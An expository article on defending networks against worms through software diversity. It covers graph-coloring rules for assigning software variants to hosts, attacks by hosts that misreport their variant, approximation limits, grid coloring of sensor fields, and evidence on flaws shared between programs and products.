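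*Distance-2 Coloring in the CONGEST Model* (2020) describes a simple method that lets hosts choose variants at the same time, provided there are more variants than any host has neighbors. All hosts start without a variant. In each phase, every host that still lacks one tries a random variant that none of its neighbors has already kept. If no neighbor tries the same variant in that phase, the host keeps it. A host always has a variant left to try because it has fewer neighbors than there are variants.

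In each phase, every remaining host has at least a 1/4 probability of getting a variant, so on average at least a quarter of them do. The number of phases therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of hosts. For a million hosts, about 50 phases are enough to reduce the expected number without a variant to one, and most networks should need fewer.

Theorists measure the speed of such methods in rounds. In each round, every host can send a message to each neighbor. *Deterministic Distributed Vertex Coloring* (2020) distinguishes the LOCAL model, in which messages may have any length, from the CONGEST model, which usually limits them to about $\log n$ bits for $n$ hosts. *Distributed $(\Delta+1)$-Coloring in $O(\sqrt{\Delta}+\log^* n)$ Rounds* (2026) gives a deterministic method for $\Delta+1$ colors, where $\Delta$ is the highest number of neighbors any host has. Its number of rounds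 grows as $\sqrt{\Delta} + \log^* n$ in both models. Here $\log^* n$ is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to $n$ to reach 1 or less, which is at most five for any network that could exist. When some hosts have very many neighbors, bounds that depend only on $n$ can be better. For the LOCAL model, *Distributed $(\Delta+1)$-Coloring in Graphs of Bounded Neighborhood Independence* (2025) gives such bounds as roughly $(\log n)^{5/3}$ rounds without randomness and $(\log \log n)^{5/3}$ with it. The only lower bound it lists is proportional to $\log^* n$, so much faster methods may exist. *Distributed Colouring with 4/3 chi Colours for Hyperbolic Random Graphs* (2026) reports similar LOCAL bounds for $\Delta$ colors, and roughly $(\log\log n)^4$ rounds with randomness for slightly fewer than $\Delta$.

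These speeds are of little use to a defender with four variants and a mail server with 50 neighbors, because they all require about 50 variants. With only four, a switching rule is more practical.

### A conflict index that takes hubs into account

Color flipping treats all same-variant neighbors alike, although sharing a variant with a hub is more dangerous than sharing one with a host that has only two neighbors. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues let a host weight its neighbors by how many neighbors those have in turn. Their local conflict index for host $u$ is

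$$\mathrm{LCI}(u) = \sum_{v} k_v^{\beta},$$

where the sum runs over the neighbors $v$ that share $u$'s variant, and $k_v$ is the number of neighbors that $v$ has. If $\beta$ is 0, the index simply counts same-variant neighbors. If $\beta$ is 1, it adds up their neighbor counts.

Suppose a host can share variant 1 with two neighbors that have three neighbors each, or variant 2 with one hub that has 300 neighbors. With $\beta = 0$, the host takes variant 2, which creates one same-variant link instead of two. With $\beta = 1$, the index is 6 for variant 1 and 300 for variant 2, so the host takes variant 1, which creates one more same-variant link but avoids sharing a variant with the hub.

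The update rule is color flipping with ties. Every host starts with a random variant, and each step picks one host at random. If none of its neighbors has the same variant, the host keeps its variant. Otherwise, it takes the variant with the lowest index, choosing at random if there is a tie. The host needs to know only its neighbors' variants and how many neighbors each neighbor has.

The proof for color flipping also works with weights if hosts don't switch on ties and each same-variant link counts as the product of the weights at its two ends. Whenever a host lowers its own index, it lowers the sum of these products, so the process must stop. At that point, a host's same-variant neighbors carry at most $1/q$ of the total weight of its neighbors. For example, suppose a host is linked to a hub with 300 neighbors and to nine other hosts with ten neighbors each. With $\beta = 1$, the total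 weight of its neighbors is 390, so even with two variants, its same-variant neighbors can carry at most 195. Because the hub alone has a weight of 300, the host never ends up with the hub's variant, as it could without weights.

#### Results on random and scale-free networks

Garcia-Lebron and colleagues first tested the rule on two networks of 1,000 hosts, averaging each result over 150 runs. One was a random graph with 15 neighbors per host. The other was scale-free, meaning that the number of neighbors per host followed a power law, in this case with an exponent of 2.5. Each of its hosts had at least five neighbors, and the average was about 12.

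In both networks, the fraction of same-variant links and the size of the largest cluster fell much faster with each added variant than under random placement. At ten variants, almost no links in either network joined hosts with the same variant, although the worst-case guarantee allows up to 10%.

Weights made almost no difference in the random graph. In the scale-free network, the best $\beta$ was close to 0 with three variants but well above 0 with nine. Surprisingly, weights reduced even the unweighted number of same-variant links, even though $\beta = 0$ minimizes that number at every step. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

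A likely explanation is that some hosts can resolve a conflict more easily than others. A host with fewer neighbors than there are variants always has a free variant to switch to. With $\beta$ above 0, a host that can't avoid every conflict tends to share its variant with such a neighbor, which then removes the conflict on its own turn. With nine variants, roughly 60% of the hosts in the scale-free network have fewer than nine neighbors, compared with fewer than 4% in the random graph. With three variants, no host in the scale-free network always has a free variant, because each has at least five neighbors. This would explain the results in all three cases, but confirming it would require a simulation that tracks individual conflicts.

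#### Communities and e-mail

Real networks often consist of groups with many internal links. To imitate them, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues split 1,000 hosts into two equal groups and varied the chance of links within and between the groups, keeping an average of ten neighbors per host. As the share of links within groups rose, more links remained between hosts running the same variant, and the biggest cluster grew.

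At one end of this range, nearly all links connect one group to the other, so the hosts can get close to a proper coloring with just two variants, one per group. At the other end, each group is a random graph with ten neighbors per host, and in theory it needs about as many variants as a random graph without communities. The test therefore doesn't fully show how hard an office network is to color. The members of an office team often all exchange files with one another, and each such set of hosts requires as many variants as it has members.

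They also tried the rule on a network of 1,133 e-mail contacts at the University Rovira i Virgili in Spain, apparently the same one Hole had used to test random placement. It has 5,451 links, or an average of 9.6 neighbors per host. Random placement would need about 18 variants there by the percolation condition, but the local rule broke the network into small clusters with a handful. It is less clear whether the weights help. With more than four variants, the largest cluster tended to be smallest when $\beta$ was near 0, yet $\beta = 1$ did better than exactly 0 over a wide range of $q$. An administrator who can't simulate the network beforehand would probably lose little by leaving out the weights.

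The time the rule takes depends on the number of variants. If there are enough for a proper coloring, the number of updates per host grows roughly with the logarithm of the network's size. With fewer variants, it can grow in proportion to the network's size, because some conflicts always remain and keep moving between hosts. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues found these rates by simulation and have no proof that the process always settles into the same kind of assignment.

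### How many variants a random graph needs

Mathematicians call the smallest number of variants that allows a proper coloring the chromatic number. Achlioptas and Naor (2007), in *The two possible values of the chromatic number of a random graph*, proved that for a large random graph it is almost certainly one of two consecutive whole numbers. The smaller one is the lowest $k$ for which

$$d < 2k \ln k ,$$

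where $d$ is the mean number of neighbors. For $d = 15$, four variants are too few, since $8 \ln 4$ is 11.1. Five satisfy the condition, since $10 \ln 5$ is 16.1. The chromatic number is therefore 5 or 6.

A simple count rules out five. There are $5^{1000}$ ways to give 1,000 hosts one of five variants each. In a random assignment, a given link has different variants at its ends with probability 0.8, and there are 7.5 links per host. The expected number of proper colorings is therefore about

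$$\left(5 \times 0.8^{7.5}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.94^{1000} \approx 10^{-28},$$

so a network of this kind almost certainly has none. With six variants, the number in brackets becomes 1.53 and the count is enormous. Many colorings in expectation don't by themselves prove that a typical network has even one, but the theorem leaves six as the only possibility.

| Method | Variants | Same-variant links, out of 7,500 |
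|---|---|---|
| Random placement | more than 15 | nearly 500 |
| Switching with the conflict index | about 10 | almost none |
| Best possible assignment | 6 | none |

The comparison even favors random placement, because its large clusters only begin to break up at 15 variants. With the same 15 variants, a switching host with fewer than 30 neighbors keeps at most one neighbor with its own variant. Almost every host in this graph has fewer than 30 neighbors, so clusters of three or more could form only around the rare exceptions.

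The gap between six and ten variants arises because large networks have colorings that hosts can't reach from a typical random start by any sequence of improvements. A defender with three to five variants can't properly color this graph by any method. With so few variants, the local rule still leaves fewer same-variant links than random placement, but its advantage shrinks as the number of neighbors grows and can be very small in dense networks.

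Giving every host the same number of neighbors would not change much. Achlioptas and Moore proved in *The Chromatic Number of Random Regular Graphs* that if every host has exactly 15 randomly chosen neighbors, the chromatic number is almost certainly 5, 6 or 7.

A network with hubs can need far fewer variants than its highest number of neighbors suggests. A mail server with 50 clients that never contact one another needs only two variants, but the rule of using one more variant than the highest number of neighbors gives 51. Arboricity, the smallest number of loop-free sets that the links can be divided into, is a better measure for such networks. It is 1 for the mail server and its clients. Kothapalli and Pemmaraju (2011), in *Distributed Graph Coloring in a Few Rounds*, note that a planner can color any network of low arboricity with few variants, however large its hubs are.

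Hosts without a planner can also keep the number of variants proportional to the network's arboricity, but it takes them longer, because the number of rounds must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of hosts, $n$. If they stop after about $k$ rounds, they need about $n^{1/k}$ times as many variants. For a million hosts, this factor is 10 at $k = 6$ and 2 at $k = 20$. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only how quickly the number of variants falls as rounds are added.

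### Hosts that lie about their variant

Local rules work only if hosts report their variants correctly, and an attacker who controls a host can make it report anything. Suppose there are two variants, and a mail server has 300 clients with no other neighbors. An attacker with an exploit for variant 1 takes over the server and makes it report variant 2. Every client on variant 2 detects a conflict and switches to variant 1, so the attacker can now exploit all 300 clients. Random assignment would have exposed only about 150.

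More variants slow this attack but don't prevent it. With three variants, the server keeps reporting each client's current variant back to it until the client happens to switch to variant 1. This takes two reports on average if the client starts on another variant. The server can send each client a different report because the clients don't compare the reports they receive.

Clients are easy to steer in this example because they have no honest neighbors. Under color flipping without ties, a host that sees $k$ neighbors, of which $\ell$ lie, ends up with at most $k/q + \ell$ neighbors that really share its variant, because each liar can hide one match. A single liar can't make a host switch to a variant that more of its honest neighbors run than run its current one, since one false report changes a count by only one. But it can break ties in the attacker's favor, and it can keep a host switching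 indefinitely by repeatedly changing its report.

Switching on ties and using weights both weaken this protection. With ties allowed, a single false report can leave a host with one more same-variant link to an honest neighbor. With $\beta = 1$, a dishonest neighbor can also exaggerate its number of neighbors. If it claims to have 10,000, its report outweighs those of all honest neighbors together, and the host almost always avoids the reported variant, even if this creates more same-variant links to honest neighbors. When there are only two variants, the dishonest neighbor then decides which one the host runs. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues don't consider dishonest hosts, and their improvement on scale-free networks depends on these unverified neighbor counts.

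Honest reports, like false ones, can help an attacker, because a compromised neighbor can request a host's variant and choose an exploit to match. Random choice avoids both problems because it involves no reports, but it produces the worst assignments of any of the rules when there is no attack. O'Donnell's dissertation examines this trade-off between the quality of an assignment and its tolerance of attack, and recommends making attackers face several coloring algorithms in the same network.

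Mixing helps because one host that reacts to its neighbors is enough to prevent a conflict on a link. Suppose half the hosts in the random graph with 15 neighbors keep a random draw from ten variants and ignore all reports, while the other half flip. If the flipping hosts avoid every conflict, same-variant links remain only between two hosts that ignore reports. A quarter of the 7,500 links connect such hosts, and a tenth of those, about 190, are same-variant. Random placement everywhere would leave 750.

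The largest clusters shrink even more. Each host that ignores reports has 0.75 same-variant neighbors on average, which is below the threshold of 1 at which large clusters form. With random placement alone, the average is 1.5, and the largest cluster contains about 58 hosts. In this mix, false reports can't mislead half the hosts, and a worm still can't spread far. About two-thirds of the hosts could ignore reports before large clusters returned.

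The calculation is optimistic, since hosts that never react leave the others with fewer ways to resolve conflicts. A mix also only partly protects the mail server's clients. If half of them keep a random draw, a server that misreports its variant still exposes about 225 of the 300, fewer than under color flipping but more than under random choice. O'Donnell and Sethu's finding that hybrids tolerate attacks better than any single strategy comes from simulations on one e-mail graph. In a network where most hosts depend on a few servers, random choice for the servers' clients may be safer, unless the administrator can check the servers' variants independently.

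## Central planning for networks with many neighbors per host

A planner with a map of all the links can repair assignments in which local rules get stuck. In the ring of four hosts that run A, A, B and B, a planner can change the variants on the second and third hosts at the same time and remove every same-variant link. Finding such combinations is much harder in a large network. If hosts have many more neighbors than there are variants, even the best assignment leaves a lot of same-variant links.

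### Max q-Cut

The planner wants to give each host one of $q$ variants so that as few links as possible connect hosts with the same variant. Computer scientists usually maximize the number of links between different variants instead, a problem called Max $q$-Cut, or Max-Cut if $q$ is 2. The best assignments are the same, because the two kinds of link always add up to the total number of links. In *Defending Sensor Worm Attack Using Software Diversity Approach*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2011) posed this problem for wireless sensors with a limited number of software versions and addressed it with a coloring scheme based on the sensors' roles.

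With three or more variants, Max $q$-Cut is NP-hard because deciding whether a proper coloring exists is NP-hard, and one exists exactly when the minimum number of same-variant links is zero. With two variants, checking for a proper coloring is easy, but finding the minimum when there is none is still NP-hard. *Fast Distributed Approximation for Max-Cut* (2017) notes that the two-variant problem is NP-hard whether or not all links have equal weight.

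Using a few more variants than the network needs doesn't remove the difficulty. In September 2026, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT published a proof that finding a proper coloring for a network that can be colored with three variants remains NP-hard even if the planner may use any fixed number of extra variants (虎嗅, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文*, 2026).

As of November 2026, no one knew whether NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, which is the P versus NP question, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Many theorists expected exact methods to need exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the standard version of this hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas. Szeider calculated in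 *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store, so it does not help a planner.

### What an efficient method can guarantee

A planner can instead use an approximation algorithm, which runs quickly and guarantees a fraction of the best possible result. Random placement, for example, puts different variants at the two ends of a fraction $1 - 1/q$ of all links on average, so it achieves at least that fraction of the best possible number. Color flipping has the same guarantee in the worst case. According to *Complex Semidefinite Programming and Max-k-Cut* (2018), nobody had a better guarantee for any number of variants until 1994.

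That year Goemans and Williamson introduced a method based on semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that computers can carry out efficiently. With two variants, it works as follows:

1. Give each host an arrow of length 1, in a space with as many dimensions as necessary.
2. Turn the arrows so that neighbors point as far apart as possible. If the arrows of two neighbors form an angle $\theta$, their link counts as $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$, which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for identical ones. The program maximizes the sum over all links.
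3. Draw a random plane through the origin. Hosts whose arrows lie on one side get variant 1, and the others get variant 2.

Any assignment corresponds to arrows that all point in one of two opposite directions, so the sum in step 2 is at least as high as the number of links between different variants in the best assignment. The random plane separates two neighbors with probability $\theta/\pi$. This probability is at least 0.878 times their link's contribution to the sum in step 2, and the ratio is lowest when $\theta$ is about 134 degrees. On average, the method therefore achieves at least 0.878 times the highest possible number of links between different variants.

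In the six-host office, A, B and C are all neighbors of one another. If they were the whole network, the best arrows would point 120 degrees apart. Each link would count as 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Every random plane would separate two of the three links, which is the most any assignment of two variants can separate. Random placement would separate 1.5 links on average.

Frieze and Jerrum extended the method to more variants. The target angle between arrows is 120 degrees for three variants and 109.5 degrees for four. The method then draws one random direction per variant and assigns each host the variant whose direction is closest to its arrow. Ni (2026), in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut*, lists the best guarantees for three and four variants and proves new limits on what any efficient method could achieve.

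| Variants | Random placement | Best known guarantee | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.957 |

All the limits assume that P and NP differ. The first two also depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which was proposed in 2002 and says that certain problems remain hard even when a rough answer is enough. *Classifying Approximation Algorithms* (2021) describes how the conjecture rules out any improvement on 0.878, and Ni cites the corresponding result for three variants. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, with a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Semidefinite programming therefore gives the best guarantee an efficient method can have for two or three variants, though there is still room for improvement with four.

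If a network with 1,000 links has a proper coloring with four variants, semidefinite programming leaves at most 143 same-variant links on average, compared with 250 under random placement. Ni's results imply that no efficient method can guarantee fewer than about 35 on every such network.

If the best assignment still has 200 same-variant links, the method guarantees only 0.857 of 800, or about 686 links between different variants, while random placement gives 750. The guarantee is better than random placement only if the best assignment puts different variants at the two ends of more than 87.5% of the links. Actual results can be much better than the guarantee, but a planner can't rely on that in a network where hosts have many neighbors.

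With three or more variants, the planner also has no efficient method that guarantees staying within, say, ten times the minimum number of same-variant links, which are the links a worm can spread across. If the minimum were zero, such a method would have to find a proper coloring.

In practice, planners often use methods without any guarantee. *Mitigating Malicious Packets Attack via Vulnerability-aware Heterogeneous Network Devices Assignment* uses simulated annealing, which resembles color flipping but sometimes accepts a switch that makes the assignment worse, so that the search can leave assignments that no single switch can improve. It accepts fewer of these worsening switches as the search goes on. To handle larger networks, the method divides the graph into segments.

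These methods are all designed to reduce the number of same-variant links, but a network with fewer of them doesn't always contain a worm better. In the earlier network of 100 hosts, the groups of five had twice as many same-variant links as the trees, but a worm could reach only a fifth as many hosts. This suggests another strategy for networks with many neighbors per host.

### Coloring areas of ground

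Yang, Zhu and Cao (2008), in *Improving sensor network immunity under worm attacks*, wanted to protect networks of cheap wireless sensors. These sensors lack the hardware and operating system protections of larger computers, so a buffer overflow can be enough to take one over. Yang and colleagues showed in experiments on Mica2 motes, a common type of sensor, that a worm could exploit this weakness. They warned that an attacker might compromise a whole network by sending a single packet.

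The simulation had 10,000 sensors and four variants. With a radio range of 30 m, each sensor has about 28 neighbors, which corresponds to one sensor per 100 square meters. At that density, a circle 30 m across contains about seven sensors on average, all within range of one another. A proper coloring would therefore need at least seven variants in an average spot and more in crowded ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore color areas of ground instead of single sensors. They divide the field into a grid of cells, give all the sensors in a cell the same variant, and give adjacent cells different variants. A worm can infect every sensor in the cell where it starts, but sensors in the surrounding cells are immune to its exploit.

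For this to work, a sensor's radio must not reach across an adjacent cell to the next cell with the same variant. In a square grid, each side of a cell must be at least as long as the radio range. A sensor can then reach only its own cell and the eight around it. Larger cells are also safe, but a worm can infect more sensors in each one. At a range of 30 m, the smallest safe cell contains about nine sensors.

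Four cells that meet at a corner are all within reach of one another, so a square grid needs at least four variants. Four are enough, because the planner can alternate variants 1 and 2 in one row, alternate 3 and 4 in the next, and repeat these two rows across the field.

#### The backtracking search

Yang and colleagues assign the variants with a backtracking search. It goes through the cells in order and gives each one a variant that no adjacent cell has yet. If adjacent cells already use all four variants, the search returns to the previous cell, tries another variant there and continues. If that cell has no other option, the search goes back further.

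Suppose the first row begins with variants 1, 2 and 3, and the search puts variant 4 in the first cell of the second row. The next cell touches all four variants, with 4 to its left and 1, 2 and 3 above it. The search backs up, changes the first cell of the second row to variant 3, and can then use variant 4 in the second cell.

Yang and colleagues state a polynomial running time for their algorithm, but this holds only if the search never backtracks. Each cell has at most eight adjacent cells to check, so a single pass takes time proportional to the number of cells. With repeated backtracking, the search could in the worst case try a large share of all $4^n$ assignments of four variants to $n$ cells. For a field of one square kilometer with cells 30 m wide, $n$ is about 1,100.

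On a regular grid, this is more a flaw in the analysis than a practical problem, because the repeated rows give a coloring without any search. Even the search never backtracks on a full rectangular grid if it works row by row and always tries the lowest-numbered variant first.

Irregular areas can be harder to color. If they touch only along borders, like countries on a map, four variants are always enough. Вильтовский, in *Математики нашли быстрый способ решить головоломку, над которой бились 174 года*, reports a new algorithm that finds such a coloring in time roughly proportional to the number of areas, whereas the previous method's time grew with the square of that number. But sensors near a shared corner can reach each other even if their areas share no border. With these extra contacts, the graph may no longer be planar, and then four variants may not be enough.

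### Sensors that land off target

The plan assigns a variant to each sensor according to where it is supposed to go. If an operator drops sensors from an aircraft, some will land elsewhere, and a misplaced sensor can bring two cells with the same variant into contact. Let $m$ be the number of sensors in each cell, and let $p_0$ be the probability that a given sensor from one cell lands within range of a given sensor from a nearby cell with the same variant. There are $m^2$ such pairs, and one contact is enough for the worm to cross. Yang and colleagues put the probability that the two cells touch at

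$$p = 1 - (1 - p_0)^{m^2}.$$

Even rare errors matter because the exponent is the square of the number of sensors per cell. If $p_0$ is 0.5%, two cells with nine sensors each touch with a probability of 33%. With 12 sensors per cell, the probability is 51%.

The formula treats the sensor pairs as independent, although they share sensors. A sensor that lands far off target is likely to come within range of several sensors from the other cell. This concentrates the contacts in fewer pairs of cells, so the formula overstates the probability that two cells touch, which is harmless for a planner.

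Whether a worm can cross the whole field depends on how many cells touch. This is again a percolation problem, but with cells instead of hosts as the units. Yang and colleagues observed that large clusters appear when $p$ reaches about 0.4 to 0.5, which agrees well with theory. In the repeated pattern, the cells of one variant form their own square grid, and the exact threshold for random connections between nearest neighbors on such a grid is 0.5. Occasional contacts between diagonal cells would lower the threshold a little.

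For cells with nine sensors, keeping $p$ below 0.4 requires a $p_0$ below about 0.63%. The smallest safe cells leave no margin for error, because two sensors at the facing edges of same-variant cells may be only just out of range. Making each cell 40 m wide instead of 30 m leaves a margin of 10 m, so $p_0$ falls sharply if most sensors land within a few meters of their targets. But each cell then contains 16 sensors instead of nine, which raises the number of sensor pairs between two cells from 81 to 256 and lets the worm infect more sensors even if no cells touch. The best cell size therefore depends on how accurately the operator can place the sensors.

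### Results against random placement and color flipping

Yang and colleagues compared their plan with random placement and with O'Donnell and Sethu's color-flipping rule. With either alternative, the largest same-variant cluster contained nearly 2,500 of the 10,000 sensors, almost every sensor running that variant. With the plan, the largest cluster contained about 200 sensors.

They also simulated how the worm spreads. After ten time units, it had infected 25% of the sensors under random placement and 3.2% or 4.76% under the plan, depending on the settings. Both figures for the plan are above the 2% that a cluster of 200 would account for, presumably because the worm started from several sensors.

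Random placement of four variants fails because a sensor with 28 neighbors shares its variant with about seven of them. The condition from Cohen and colleagues would require more than 28 variants here, but it applies to networks where short loops are rare. Nearby sensors have mostly the same neighbors, so many of the links from a newly infected sensor lead back to sensors that already have the worm. For devices scattered at random on a plane, large clusters therefore appear only when each device has about 4.5 same-variant neighbors, instead of one, and seven is still well above that. Random placement would need at least seven variants to break up the large clusters, while the plan works with four.

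After color flipping, a sensor with 28 neighbors shares its variant with at most seven of them, and usually fewer. But the remaining same-variant links run in all directions, and no sensor can identify which of them connect large clusters. In these simulations, the worm could still reach almost every sensor with the flawed variant.

The plan contains the worm even though it has more same-variant links than random placement, which makes it a worse solution to Max $q$-Cut. All of its same-variant links are inside the cells, where extra links don't let the worm reach any more sensors. If the sensors are scattered at random, a sensor in a cell 30 m wide shares it with about nine others on average (sensors are more likely to be in crowded cells), and nearly all of them are within range. A sensor therefore has about 8.8 same-variant neighbors, compared with seven under random placement, and 31%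 of all links are same-variant instead of 25%.

The epidemic threshold would also be a misleading measure of the plan, because it is probably no higher than under random placement, even though the plan keeps an outbreak from leaving the cell where it starts.

### What the plan gives up

Under the plan, once the worm infects one sensor, the whole cell is lost. That is a small fraction of the 2,500 sensors, but the losses are all in one place. Random placement leaves about three-quarters of the sensors in every part of the field uninfected, while the plan can leave a square 30 m wide with no trustworthy sensors. In a network used to detect intruders or forest fires, such a gap could matter more than a larger number of scattered losses.

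The loss also grows with the number of places where an attack begins. An attacker who infects one sensor in each of 50 cells that run the flawed variant gains about 450 sensors. A field of one square kilometer has only about 280 such cells, and reaching all of them would compromise as many sensors as an outbreak under random placement. A strong transmitter could make reaching them fairly easy, because the attacker's radio isn't limited to the sensors' 30 m range.

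A worm might also spread through the network's normal traffic, since sensors usually pass data from neighbor to neighbor until it reaches a base station. If an infected sensor can address a packet to a distant one, sensors with other variants may forward the exploit without becoming infected. The worm's reach then no longer depends on radio range, and the cells add no protection beyond what the number of variants provides. To prevent this, sensors would have to refuse, or at least check, packets addressed to other sensors outside their neighborhood.

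Coloring by area can work in other networks if their hosts form small groups with many internal links and few links to other groups. The planner treats each group as a node, colors the graph of groups and gives all hosts in a group the same variant. Each group must contain fewer hosts than the number that run each variant. In the test network that Garcia-Lebron and colleagues split into two groups of 500, coloring by group would let a worm infect 500 hosts, while random placement of four variants would expose only about 250. A random graph has no suitable groups.

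If the groups are small enough that neighboring hosts within each one can run different variants, mixing variants inside each group is better, as in the six-host office. Contiguous regions of a single variant can also help in router networks, where the surviving routers have to stay connected.

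## Variants that share flaws, differ in strength or cost more

Coloring stops a worm only if an exploit for one variant fails on the variants next to it. A worm can still spread between different variants if they share a flaw or if the attacker has an exploit for each. Variants also differ in price and in how hard they are to attack, so the best assignment isn't always the one with the fewest same-variant links.

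### Independently written programs

Supporters of N-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

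Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They don't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

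The overlap varied widely between pairs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on all of those cases, although independence would predict less than one joint failure. But of the 90 pairs from different universities in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. A defender who knows which pairs overlap can avoid placing them on neighboring hosts.

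The experiment counted wrong answers to random inputs, and most wrong answers don't let an attacker take over a machine. But attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so a worm can still exploit a shared flaw that random testing almost never triggers.

AI coding agents could remove the main obstacle to having more variants, which is the cost of writing them. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models in five coding tools, each writing the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistake in a million more. The other 21 had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains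 them.

Changing the tool or the language didn't reliably help. Of 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 81 out of 146 such pairs in different languages. Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions, because a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That benefit doesn't carry over to a colored network, where each host runs only one variant and so can't take a vote.

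### Flaws common to products on the market

Most defenders choose among existing products, for which public records of flaws are more direct evidence. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 11 operating systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families. They found that most pairs shared relatively few flaws. They assumed that one exploit works on every system a flaw affects, which is pessimistic because an attacker may need a separate exploit for each.

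Li, Feng and Hankin (2018), in *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources*, turned such records into a similarity score. If $V_x$ and $V_y$ are the sets of known flaws in products $x$ and $y$, then

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y) = \frac{|V_x \cap V_y|}{|V_x \cup V_y|},$$

the number of flaws in both products divided by the number in at least one of them. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The first two columns of numbers below come from their data for 1999 to 2016, and the last two follow from their counts.

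| First and second product | Flaws in common | Similarity | Share of first product's flaws | Share of second product's flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 8.1, Windows 10 | 421 | 0.70 | 74% | 93% |
| Windows XP, Windows 7 | 328 | 0.28 | 68% | 32% |
| Ubuntu 14.04, Debian 8.0 | 195 | 0.21 | 32% | 38% |
| Windows 7, Mac OS X 10.5 | 109 | 0.08 | 11% | 26% |
| Chrome, Firefox | 15 | 0.005 | 1% | 1% |
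| Windows 10, Ubuntu 14.04 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues use the score as the probability that an exploit for one product also works on the other, which is too optimistic. A worm that exploits a randomly chosen Windows XP flaw also works on Windows 7 in 68% of cases, but the score is 0.28. The score is lower because it also counts the many Windows 7 flaws that the worm never uses. A planner needs the transfer rate, which is an attack's success rate on a different variant divided by its success rate on the variant it was built for. The last two columns estimate this rate in each direction.

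A score of 0 can also be misleading because, as Li and colleagues concede, many database entries omit some of the affected products. Windows XP and Windows 10 have no recorded flaw in common, but Microsoft stopped supporting XP in 2014, a year before it released Windows 10, so there was little reason to check whether new flaws also affected XP.

Products from different vendors can share flaws through common code or a common standard. One vulnerability entry from 2016 concerns the HTTP/2 protocol and lists Edge, Internet Explorer, Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Opera. If two competing web servers both use OpenSSL for encryption, an OpenSSL exploit can work on both, and alternating the servers gives no protection against it. In *Software diversity*, Neti, Somayaji and Locasto imagine a library such as GnuTLS that could replace OpenSSL without other changes. A planner could then use graph coloring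 to choose each host's library separately from its server.

New releases of the same product are usually poor variants. In *Network Diversity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of Chrome released nine minutes apart from different development branches. They found changes in 9,338 of roughly 75,000 files and took this as a sign that even close versions can differ. But the line counts imply that nearly 99% of the smaller version's 14.75 million lines also appear in the larger one, so most of its flaws probably do too.

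### Worms with several exploits

Variants that share no flaws still don't stop an attacker who has an exploit for each one. Stuxnet used four previously unknown flaws and had infected about 100,000 hosts by September 2010. A worm that can contact every host and has exploits for $m$ of $q$ equally common variants infects a share $m/q$ of the hosts. On a sparser link graph, a second exploit lets the worm use every link between hosts running the two affected variants, even in a proper coloring.

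Suppose 10,000 hosts form a 100-by-100 grid, and each is linked to the hosts directly above, below, left and right of it. Assigning two variants in a checkerboard pattern gives a proper coloring, so a worm with one exploit cannot spread beyond its first host. A worm with exploits for both variants infects all 10,000 hosts, the same as in a monoculture.

More variants help, but their arrangement matters. With four, the planner can alternate 1 and 2 in one row and 3 and 4 in the next. An attacker with exploits for 1 and 2 can then spread along a whole row of 100 hosts, and one with exploits for 1 and 3 can spread along a whole column. An attacker with exploits for 1 and 4 can't spread, because those hosts touch only at the corners.

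With five variants, the planner can also give the four neighbors of every host four different variants. One way is to number the variants 0 to 4, add 1 for each step to the right and 2 for each step down, and start again at 0 after 4. Each host then has at most one neighbor on any other variant, so two exploits never open a cluster of more than two hosts.

| Exploits | Two variants | Four variants | Five variants |
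|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | – | 7,500 | about 150 |
| 4 | – | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The table gives the largest cluster when the attacker picks the best combination of exploits. The five-variant pattern is a distance-2 coloring, meaning that hosts up to two links apart all run different variants. It limits the damage from two exploits on any link graph, but it needs more variants than the best-connected host has neighbors, which rules it out for most networks with hubs.

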